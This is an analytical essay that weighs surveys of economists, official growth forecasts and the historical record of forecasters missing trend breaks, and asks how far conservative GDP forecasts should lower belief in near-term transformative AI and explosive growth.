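On average, the economists gave the slow scenario a 39 percent chance, the moderate one 47 percent and the rapid one 14 percent. The slow scenario is already out of date in one respect, because AI solved many open problems in mathematics in 2026.

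### Half a point above the official forecasts

| Median forecast of annual US growth | 2025–2029, expected | 2025–2029, rapid AI | 2045–2049, expected | 2045–2049, rapid AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI specialists | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| US public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The researchers compared the economists' median with nine government and private growth forecasts for 2025–2029, including those of the Federal Reserve, CBO, the IMF, the OECD and Goldman Sachs. Eight of the nine are between 1.9 and 2.1 percent, and only the White House budget office's, at 2.8 percent, is higher than the economists' median. Two of the forecasts extend to the late 2040s, when they put growth at 1.3 and 1.6 percent, about a point lower than the economists do.

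Economists forecast more growth as individuals than institutions publish, as one would expect if institutions were cautious. But the difference is half a percentage point, a tiny part of the distance to 30 percent. Caution may not explain all of that difference, because US growth had averaged 2.4 percent over the previous five years and the survey page showed respondents the historical data. In the slow scenario, the economists' median for 2025–2029 is 2.0 percent, the same as the typical official forecast.

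The economists expect rapid AI progress to add surprisingly little to growth. In the late 2040s, they expect growth of 3.5 percent if progress is rapid and 2.0 percent if it is slow. The 1.5-point difference equals Goldman Sachs' 2023 estimate for AI that could do a quarter of work tasks.

Respondents also gave a range they thought had an 80 percent chance of containing the true growth rate. For the late 2040s, the economists' median range is 0.4 to 5.0 percent overall and 1.0 to 7.0 percent with rapid AI. The AI specialists' range with rapid AI is 2.3 to 9.3 percent. The researchers fitted a bell curve to each person's answers and combined the curves to estimate how likely each group thought growth above 10 percent was. The estimates are 0.9 percent overall and 5 percent with rapid AI for the economists, and 1.4 and 10.4 percent for the AI specialists.

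The economists took mass withdrawal from work more seriously than very fast growth. If AI advanced rapidly, they put the chance at about one in seven that less than 45 percent of adults would be working or looking for work by 2050, down from 62.6 percent in 2025.

The researchers did not ask how likely growth of 30 percent was, and a bell curve is a poor guide to such extremes, as it is in a fan chart. The ranges are more reliable, and in them about three-quarters of the economists put the chance of growth above 6.9 percent in the late 2040s at no more than one in ten, so they can't have thought explosive growth was likelier than that. But an economist who thought explosive growth was 5 percent likely could have given the same ranges. The survey is therefore strong evidence that most economists do not privately expect explosive growth, but much weaker evidence that they consider its chance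 negligible.

### AI's abilities or their effect on growth

Compared with these economists, people who expect explosive growth think very capable AI is more likely to arrive soon and would raise growth more. The table shows average growth in the late 2040s for each combination of beliefs, assuming growth of 2.4 percent if the rapid scenario doesn't happen.

| | Rapid AI brings 3.5 percent growth | Rapid AI brings 30 percent growth |
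|---|---|---|
| 14 percent chance of rapid AI | 2.6% | 6.3% |
| Rapid AI certain | 3.5% | 30% |

The economists' average forecast would rise by 0.9 points if they became certain of rapid AI but kept their view of its effects. It would rise by 3.7 points if they kept their odds of rapid AI but accepted that it would bring explosive growth. Their disagreement about growth is therefore larger than the one about the odds of rapid AI, but most of the gap closes only if both beliefs change.

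The researchers measured the same two disagreements among the economists themselves. They divided the variance of the combined forecasts, a measure of how widely they spread, into four parts:

| Source of the spread in economists' growth forecasts | 2025–2029 | 2045–2049 |
|---|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% | 75.3% |
| Disagreement between economists about growth within a scenario | 16.1% | 19.4% |
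| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 5.0% |
| Disagreement between economists about which scenario will happen | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Economists' disagreement about how a given level of AI would affect growth is more than fifty times as large as their disagreement about which level will arrive. But most of the spread comes from each economist's uncertainty about their own forecast.

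The ratio of fifty understates how much AI's abilities matter. A quarter of the economists gave the rapid scenario a chance of about 7 percent or less, and another quarter gave it 20 percent or more. Since they typically expected rapid AI to add about one percentage point to growth, that 13-point difference in odds changes average growth by only 0.13 points. If they had all expected rapid AI to bring 30 percent growth, the same difference would have changed average growth by 3.6 points. The researchers also capped growth at 10 percent to stop extreme forecasts from dominating the result.

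Tom Cunningham concluded from his compilation of forecasts that the disagreement was about AI, not economics. His conclusion and the survey's finding can both be right, because he compared published estimates based on very different assumptions about AI, whereas the survey asked everyone to imagine the same AI. His conclusion explains much of the gap between Acemoglu's model and Korinek's, but it doesn't explain why economists who assume AI that outperforms people at most tasks still forecast 3.5 percent growth.

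The economists seem to doubt that AI would replace most workers, even if it could do their jobs better. If AI advances rapidly, they expect workers to receive 45 percent of US output in 2050, compared with about 55 percent now. In the growth models above, full automation pushes that share towards zero. If capital received the other 55 percent, the sum in Erdil and Besiroglu's condition for accelerating growth would be 0.55 + 0.32 = 0.87, below the required 1. The economists' growth forecasts are therefore consistent with standard growth theory.

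Assuming rapid AI progress, 23 percent of the economists forecast growth of at least 5 percent a year for 2025–2029. Their median forecast was that 46.6 percent of adults would be in the labour force in 2050, compared with 58 percent among the other economists.

### The reasons they gave

The economists' most common reason for forecasting modest growth was slow adoption. They compared AI with earlier technologies that had spread slowly, and one noted that the typical manufacturer took fifty years to switch to electricity. This is a good argument about growth before 2030, but it is less convincing for the late 2040s. By then, AI with the rapid scenario's abilities would have existed for at least fourteen years, yet the economists' growth forecast for that period is only 0.2 points higher.

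The economists did not expect especially slow adoption either. With rapid AI progress, their median forecast is that people will use generative AI for 24 percent of working hours in 2030 and 62 percent in 2050. In the model by Korinek, Jones and colleagues, that much use in 2030 would put growth between 5.4 and 15.4 percent. The comparison is rough, because the economists forecast average growth over five years and the model gives growth in only the last of those years. It still suggests that the economists expect AI use to raise growth much less than it does in the model.

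Others expected an ageing population, lower immigration, trade wars and climate change to offset part of the gains. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, some mentioned that power plants, data centres and robot factories take years to build, and several doubted that a developed economy could sustain double-digit growth. One economist argued that GDP would miss part of the benefit. People get a lot of use out of ChatGPT without paying much for it, and if AI makes medical diagnoses cheaper, measured output in that field could fall.

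Respondents with the highest growth forecasts put more weight on research, expecting AI to make scientific breakthroughs large enough to outweigh the other obstacles. One economist in this group still thought sustainable growth could not exceed about 20 percent, because consumption, natural resources and politics would limit it.

### How far the survey can settle the question

Only 3 percent of the invited economists and AI specialists completed the survey. The economists who took part were younger and more often European than those invited, and only two came from the list of prominent economists. The researchers gave more weight to the underrepresented groups, which lowered the rapid forecast for the late 2040s from 4.0 to 3.5 percent. With these weights, one economist's answers counted about thirteen times as much as another's.

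A second survey reduces this worry. In February 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute put a shorter version of the questions to its regular panel of experts, including 54 economists from a group made up mostly of professors. The economists gave rapid AI a median chance of 20 percent, twice the 10 percent in the main survey, but their growth forecasts were similar, at 2.5 percent for 2025–2029 and 4.0 percent for the late 2040s with rapid AI. Computer scientists on the panel expected 5.5 percent in that scenario. The two surveys used the same scenarios, so they share any flaws in the wording.

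The Clark Center's *AI and Growth* reports a simpler poll from 2025, which asked panels of leading US and European economists whether AI would substantially increase growth. Most of the US panel agreed that AI would raise productivity but were unsure by how much. "Substantially" could mean half a percentage point or ten, so the poll gives little evidence about whether economists expect explosive growth.

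Anchoring is a more serious problem for the test of institutional caution. One superforecaster adjusted projections from the CBO, the Federal Reserve and the OECD. If many respondents did the same, their forecasts were not independent of the institutions', and official caution could have influenced them even though no employer was watching. The researchers suggest that respondents may have relied too heavily on the historical data in front of them.

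Some respondents also seem not to have accepted the rapid scenario as written. One economist doubted that systems based on language models could reach that level. Those who departed from the description most often assumed faster progress in thinking and slower progress in robotics. That would leave physical work as a bottleneck and remove much of the growth that the full scenario might bring. Some of the apparent disagreement about economics may therefore be disagreement about how fast robotics will progress.

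The choice of years leaves the largest gap. The first forecast period ends at the start of 2030, before the date for which the scenarios describe AI's abilities, and the second begins in 2045, so a boom in between would appear in neither. One economist explained in a forecast that growth in the five years after 2045 would be lower if companies had already finished adopting AI than if they were still adopting it. The researchers did not ask about growth in the 2030s, and filled the gap by assuming that growth changes steadily from one period to the next. Under that assumption, the US economy in 2050 is 25 percent larger with rapid AI than in the economists' main forecast.

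## Whether conservative forecasts are evidence against near-term transformative AI

Suppose someone thinks there is a 30 percent chance that transformative AI will arrive by 2036. They then learn that none of the major banks, central banks or international institutions has published a forecast or scenario with growth of 30 percent a year. How far this should lower their estimate depends on how much more likely the institutions would be to publish one if transformative AI were near. If they would publish the same forecasts whether it was ten years away or a century away, the forecasts are no evidence about when it will arrive.

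### How far belief should fall

Bayes' theorem gives the size of the change. Call transformative AI "near" if it arrives by 2036 and "far" if it doesn't, and let "silence" mean that no institution publishes an explosive scenario:

P(near, given silence) = P(near) × P(silence if near) / [P(near) × P(silence if near) + P(far) × P(silence if far)]

Assume a 98 percent chance of silence if transformative AI is far off. The other 2 percent allows for an institution that publishes an explosive scenario as a precaution or by mistake. If the chance of silence is 90 percent when transformative AI is near, then:

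0.30 × 0.90 / (0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.98) = 0.28

Belief falls by only two points. If the chance of silence is 40 percent when transformative AI is near, the same forecasts cut belief in half:

0.30 × 0.40 / (0.30 × 0.40 + 0.70 × 0.98) = 0.15

| Belief before seeing the forecasts | After, if silence is 90 percent likely when transformative AI is near | After, if silence is 40 percent likely |
|---|---|---|
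| 5% | 4.6% | 2.1% |
| 10% | 9.3% | 4.3% |
| 30% | 28% | 15% |
| 60% | 58% | 38% |

An explosive scenario would be much stronger evidence than its absence. With the first set of numbers, institutions publish such a scenario 10 percent of the time when transformative AI is near and 2 percent of the time when it is far off, so seeing one would raise the probability that it is near from 30 to 68 percent.

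The choice between 90 and 40 percent depends on how likely two steps are. An institution publishes an explosive scenario only if its economists recognise that such growth may be coming and then decide to put it in a forecast. A 40 percent chance of silence implies a 60 percent chance that both happen, or about 77 percent for each step if the two are equally likely. A 90 percent chance of silence implies only a 10 percent chance that both happen, for example a 50 percent chance that the economists recognise it and a 20 percent chance that they then publish it.

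The evidence on the second step favours a low figure. A task-based estimate cannot produce lasting explosive growth, a baseline shows only the most likely path, and the World Bank took the ceiling for its most optimistic scenario from the historical record. None of the seven official documents that describe explosive growth gives both a rate and a probability for it. The IMF's October scenarios come closest to a direct test. They appeared ten months after its workshop on AI that can do most human work, and even the most optimistic of them stayed close to ordinary growth.

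The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), which produces the UK government's official forecasts, says in its *Forecast evaluation report* (2026) that its central forecast is conditional on there being no positive or negative shocks, although such shocks are "inevitable and often large". Explosive growth would be the largest positive shock on record, so this forecast would leave it out even if the OBR's economists were worried about it. The OBR covers other outcomes with scenarios, but these also stay close to the central forecast. In its *Alternative scenarios for trend productivity* (2025), productivity grows by 1.2 percent a year in the good case and 0.3 percent in the bad one.

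Economists who were convinced that explosive growth was coming might break with convention, so a one in five chance that they would publish such a forecast could be too low. If they had an even chance of recognising that explosive growth was coming, and an even chance of publishing once they did, the chance of silence would be 75 percent. Their silence would then lower belief in explosive growth from 30 to 25 percent, which is still much closer to the first case than to the second.

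Counting more institutions doesn't change this much. If ten had decided independently, ten omissions at 90 percent each would lower belief to 15 percent. But they share inputs and conventions, so once a reader knows that one baseline leaves out explosive growth by convention, a second that does the same adds almost no evidence.

### How forecasters did when trends broke

The first step, recognising a break before it comes, is easier to check because economists have missed many of them. *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?* (An, Jalles and Loungani, 2018) compared forecasts with outcomes in 63 countries from 1992 to 2014. It counted 153 recessions, defined as calendar years in which output fell. In April of the year before, the average private forecast (the "consensus") predicted only 5 of them, and the IMF predicted 6.

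These counts allow the same calculation as above, with real frequencies in place of assumed ones:

| Consensus forecast | Years with this forecast | Years that turned out to be recessions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth, in April of the year before | 1,293 | 148 | 11.4% |
| Recession, in April of the year before | 13 | 5 | 38% |
| Growth, in October of the same year | 1,155 | 35 | 3% |
| Recession, in October of the same year | 151 | 118 | 78% |

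Recessions occurred in 11.7 percent of all years. A forecast of growth made in April of the year before should have lowered the estimated chance of a recession only to 11.4 percent. It gave almost no reassurance, because forecasters predicted growth almost every time, whether or not a recession followed. Forecasts of recession were rare, but such a forecast more than tripled the odds of a recession. By October of the year being forecast, the forecasts were quite informative.

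The forecasters missed booms as well. An and colleagues counted 175 cases in which a country's growth for the year exceeded its own average by more than one standard deviation. Forecasts for those years started out at ordinary growth rates and were still about 1.5 percentage points too low in December of the boom year.

According to an analyst's count of forecasts since 1988, reported by BNN Bloomberg (2019), the IMF had predicted fewer than a quarter of downturns even by the spring of the year in which they happened. The downturns it did predict included those in Equatorial Guinea, Papua New Guinea and Nauru.

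An and colleagues do not settle why forecasters miss recessions. They lean somewhat toward a lack of information over a lack of incentives, because forecasters also miss booms, and a forecaster who feared looking foolish over a false alarm would have less to fear from predicting a good year. They also mention that standard economic models may be unable to generate large swings away from a steady state. If the models are the reason, the economists who leave out explosive growth are sincere, but their forecasts still provide little evidence about whether it is coming.

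Recessions are an imperfect comparison, however. Many start with a shock that nobody could have foreseen a year earlier, whereas AI's progress is visible in public tests. Lasting changes in productivity growth are closer to what AI might cause, and the United States has had two large ones since 1970.

Economists now date the acceleration in productivity growth to the mid-1990s, when the trend began to rise from about 1.5 percent a year to nearly 3 percent. *Learning and Shifts in Long-Run Productivity Growth* (Edge, Laubach and Williams, 2004) collected the estimates of trend growth that forecasters published at the time.

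| Published early in | CBO | White House Council of Economic Advisers | Survey of Professional Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 1.3% | 1.2% | 1.6% |
| 1997 | 1.2% | 1.2% | 1.4% |
| 1999 | 1.8% | 1.3% | 1.7% |
| 2000 | 2.3% | 2.0% | 2.4% |
| 2001 | 2.7% | 2.3% | 2.5% |
| 2004 | 2.2% | 2.1% | 2.6% |

Two of the three estimates were lower in 1997 than in 1995, when the acceleration was already under way. The White House economists had raised theirs by only a tenth of a point by 1999. Part of the delay was due to the official data. Federal Reserve policymakers had suspected from companies' own accounts that productivity was speeding up, and Alan Greenspan, the chairman, came to distrust the official figures. Statisticians later revised those figures a good deal, and the revisions supported the policymakers' suspicion.

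Edge and colleagues found that a very simple rule reproduces these forecasts well:

new estimate = old estimate + 0.115 × (latest year's growth − old estimate)

After a permanent jump in growth, this rule closes a little under half of the gap between its forecast and the new growth rate in five years, and about 70 percent of it in ten. Because the rule uses only past growth, a forecaster who follows it will publish the same number the year before a break whether or not the break is coming. The forecast therefore should not change anyone's view of how likely a break is.

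The same delay produced the opposite error in the 1970s. In 1971, after the strong post-war decades, the Council of Economic Advisers put trend productivity growth at 2.8 percent. It cut the figure to 2.4 percent in 1974, 2.1 percent in 1977 and 1.5 percent in 1979, several years after the slowdown had begun.

Forecasters who finally accept a new trend can then fail to predict its end. After 2001, US productivity grew faster than forecasters expected, even though they had already raised their forecasts. In *Will the U.S. Productivity Resurgence Continue?*, Jorgenson, Ho and Stiroh then raised their projection for the next decade from 2.2 to 2.6 percent a year. Productivity growth slowed soon afterwards.

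### Fifteen years of British optimism

British forecasters made the longest run of errors in the same direction. UK productivity had grown by a little over 2 percent a year before the 2008 financial crisis, and the OBR, founded in 2010, kept predicting a return to about that rate. Its *Forecast evaluation report* (2017) explains that OBR economists believed the causes of the weakness were temporary. At first they thought firms were keeping staff they didn't need until demand recovered, but productivity stayed weak after firms began hiring again. Then they put more weight on damaged banks failing to move money to better businesses, but the banks recovered too. Productivity rose by 1.5 percent during 2016, which looked like the expected recovery, but the next year's figures were weak again.

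In March 2017, the OBR still expected trend productivity growth to reach 1.8 percent by 2021, although productivity had grown by an average of 0.2 percent a year over the previous five years. *Trend setters* (Christensen and Thwaites, 2025) reports that in November 2017 the OBR cut its forecast for the final year by 0.6 percentage points, its largest cut up to then. In March 2025, it assumed trend growth of about 1.25 percent, roughly halfway between the averages for the decades before and after the crisis, although actual growth since the pandemic had been 0.1 percent a year. In November 2025, it cut its forecast again, to 0.7 percent in 2026 and 1.0 percent in 2030 (Moore, *OBR Cuts UK GDP And Productivity Growth Forecast*).

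Christensen and Thwaites supported that last cut even though they thought productivity was rising. Official data showed it falling by 0.5 percent in the year to mid-2025, but they thought the employment figures behind this were wrong and used tax records to estimate a rise of 1.6 percent. They still backed the cut because one good year is weak evidence against more than a decade of bad ones. This is sensible, but forecasters would respond the same way to the first year of a real acceleration.

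The British record shows that official forecasts can be too high, even though they were too low in the late 1990s. For fifteen years, Britain's official forecasters predicted a productivity revival that did not come. The OBR noted in 2017 that CBO, the IMF and the OECD had made similar downward revisions.

Forecasters have therefore missed changes in both directions, and their usual mistake is to expect growth to stay at its old rate or return to it. This does not make an acceleration from AI more likely, but it means that economists would probably publish modest forecasts even in the years before one. That supports putting the chance that they would leave out a coming acceleration near 90 percent.

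Explosive growth would also be far larger than any of these breaks, so it would be much easier to see once it began. But forecasters' record does not suggest that they would predict it several years ahead.

### Forecasts of AI and forecasts of GDP

Some forecasts about AI itself can also now be checked. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compared what people had expected of the previous eighteen months with what happened. He found that superforecasters and the public had been furthest off, while AI experts did better but still expected too little progress. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they predicted for the next six months typically took six to eighteen months.

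| Subject | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, as measured by the evaluation group METR | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
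| Solving an open problem in mathematics such as a Millennium Prize problem | Median AI researcher: about 2054 | September 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Large effects on GDP or employment | Todd and most forecasters: none yet | None yet |

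Only the last row concerns growth forecasts, and there the forecasters were right. The other rows concern AI's abilities and sales, so they don't show that the IMF has forecast too little growth. So far it hasn't, at least not because of AI's effect on productivity.

The two results are easy to reconcile because revenue of $100 billion a year is about 0.3 percent of US GDP. A forecaster could be wrong about it by half and barely notice the difference in the growth figures. The effect would become visible only if revenue kept growing very fast. If it doubled every year, it would reach $3.2 trillion after five years, or about a tenth of today's US GDP. Nobody knows whether it will, and the GDP data of 2026 would look much the same either way.

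Todd is partisan in one sense, since he had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of human-level AI by 2030. He also chose which forecasts to score. But he reports his own misses, including the 7 percent chance he gave the mathematical breakthrough of happening by the end of 2027, when it happened in September 2026. His forecast of $225 billion in revenue at the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may turn out too high. The table is long, but its forecasts are not fully independent, because one unexpectedly fast trend in AI could have made most of them too low at once.

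Todd's explanation of his mistakes resembles the OBR's. In early 2025, AI progress had recently sped up, and nobody knew whether the faster pace would last. Todd often placed his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one, just as the OBR placed its productivity assumption halfway between the growth rates of the decades before and after the crisis. The new trend held in both cases, with AI progress staying fast and British productivity growth staying slow.

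These results somewhat weaken forecasts of modest growth that assume AI will remain limited, since AI has repeatedly passed the limits that forecasters expected. They do much less to weaken forecasts that assume companies will adopt AI slowly, because the share of tasks done with AI, though higher than most people predicted, was still only 5.7 percent.

Writing in AI Frontiers in May 2026, Shenk judged that the sceptics were so far "winning on points". Fewer than 10 percent of firms in most US sectors had adopted AI, wage gaps between occupations had not narrowed, and the number of patents per researcher showed no clear rise. He added that missing evidence proves little when effects take years to appear. The absence of these effects counts against near-term transformative AI only to the extent that we would expect to see them by now. Patents and wages in 2026 could easily look as they do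 even if transformative AI arrived in 2034.

### The best case for giving the forecasts weight

The first argument for the conservative forecasts is that growth in the leading economies has been steady for more than a century, through electrification, mass production, antibiotics and the internet. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Long-Term Growth Rate*, written when the 1990s boom had raised hopes of a lasting change, pointed out that most industrial countries had never sustained growth per head of close to 3 percent. It judged a substantial long-term acceleration unlikely, and none followed.

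A forecaster who had predicted no explosive growth in every decade since 1900 would have been right all twelve times. For an event that has never happened, a crude statistical rule gives the chance of it happening in the next decade as 1/(n + 2), where n is the number of past decades without the event. With twelve decades, that is one in fourteen, or about 7 percent, far below the 30 percent in the example.

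Earlier technologies that looked revolutionary, including computers, also had little effect on the growth rate. Even electricity, perhaps the most useful invention of its time, had a modest annual effect. In Cunningham's summary of Aghion and Bunel's work, AI would add 1.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth if it matched electricity's contribution in Europe in the 1920s, and 0.8 points if it matched digital technology's contribution in the United States. A 1990 comparison of the accuracy of computer chip and GDP forecasts might have looked much like Todd's table, with large surprises about the technology and none about the economy.

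The bottleneck argument is the strongest part of the case because it doesn't depend on the conventions that make official baselines uninformative. Academic economists developed it in models that can produce explosive growth, so a forecast of modest growth from these models is informative. Jones and Tonetti's slower simulation gives modest growth, for example, but the same model produces explosive growth with other inputs. The data on software releases also give the argument some direct support.

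Individual economists also expect modest growth. In a survey, they forecast only slightly more growth than official bodies do, and their forecasts stayed within the historical range even when they were asked to assume AI that surpasses people at most tasks. Investors have money at stake and no convention to follow, but according to the IMF's workshop note, real interest rates show little sign that they expect rapid growth.

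### The best case against

The reply to the historical argument is that readers should count history only once. Official forecasters get their modest figures largely by extending the past century's steady growth, so anyone who considered that record when arriving at 30 percent would be double-counting it if they lowered their estimate because of CBO's forecast. Someone who arrived at 30 percent from AI test scores alone should consider the record too, and may well end up far lower, but CBO's forecast would add little further evidence.

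The crude rule that gives 7 percent also treats the coming decade as a random draw from the same distribution as the previous twelve, in which people did nearly all the thinking. Its estimate would be the same if computers had never been invented.

Growth theory gives little support to confident scepticism either. In Potlogea and Ho's GATE simulations, growth usually accelerated a great deal even when they added obstacles. Some critics told them the model was too aggressive because it leaves out robotics and the time companies need to adopt AI. Others thought it too cautious because it leaves out technical progress in the rest of the economy. Potlogea and Ho also warn that a modeller who keeps adding bottlenecks may simply be forcing the model to give the answer they wanted. Task-based estimates carry the same risk, because the user can choose the adoption rate. GATE has errors of its own,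 so it supports being uncertain more than it supports any particular forecast.

The bottleneck argument is about how capable AI would affect growth, much more than about when it will arrive. How much this distinction matters depends on the definition of transformative AI. Cotra's definition is based on growth, so under it a good argument that bottlenecks will prevent very fast growth is an equally good argument against transformative AI. Under the more common definition, AI could do most of the work people do now while a shortage of robots, power plants or permits held growth to 5 percent for some years. A forecast of 5 percent growth could then be correct even in a decade when transformative AI arrived.

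Most of the forecasts also rely on old experiments. Todd's scoring suggests that few people in 2023, including specialists, expected what AI could do by late 2026. An economist who adopted the specialists' view in 2023 would have started with a figure that was too low and had no reason to know it.

### Weighing the two

The case against treating conservative forecasts as evidence is convincing for the published numbers, which would almost certainly have looked modest in 2026 whether or not transformative AI was near. They should therefore lower the probability of near-term transformative AI only slightly, by something like the fall from 30 to 28 percent. The private opinions of the economists behind the forecasts do support the case for, because they might have differed from the published numbers and mostly did not.

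Those opinions deserve a separate calculation. Suppose there is a 95 percent chance that most economists would privately expect modest growth if transformative AI were far off, and a 70 percent chance if it were near. Starting from 28 percent:

0.28 × 0.70 / (0.28 × 0.70 + 0.72 × 0.95) = 0.22

The 70 percent is a judgement based on the record at earlier breaks, when economists took years to recognise changes that had already begun, and on the survey respondents' tendency to anchor on past growth. Someone who trusts economists to see further ahead might put it at 40 percent and end up at 14 percent. People who disagree about how much weight the forecasts deserve mostly disagree about this number. The true fall should be somewhat smaller than either calculation suggests, because the respondents had read the official forecasts, so the two pieces of evidence overlap.

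How much people should update on the bottleneck argument depends on whether they had already considered it. A reader meeting it for the first time has good reason to lower their estimate of the probability of explosive growth by 2036, perhaps by more than all the forecasts together would justify. They have much less reason to push back their estimate of when AI will be able to do most work. After updating, they should give less weight to economists whose views rest on the same argument, to avoid counting it twice.

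Near-term forecasts are good evidence that explosive growth had not started by late 2026. The IMF used data on investment, hiring and trade from most of 2026 to forecast 3.4 percent growth for 2027, and forecasters in An and colleagues' study had spotted about three-quarters of recessions by October of the year they happened. If output had already begun to grow several times faster than usual, the October forecasts would very likely have shown it. But for someone asking about 2034, even a perfect forecast for 2027 could rule out only the earliest dates.
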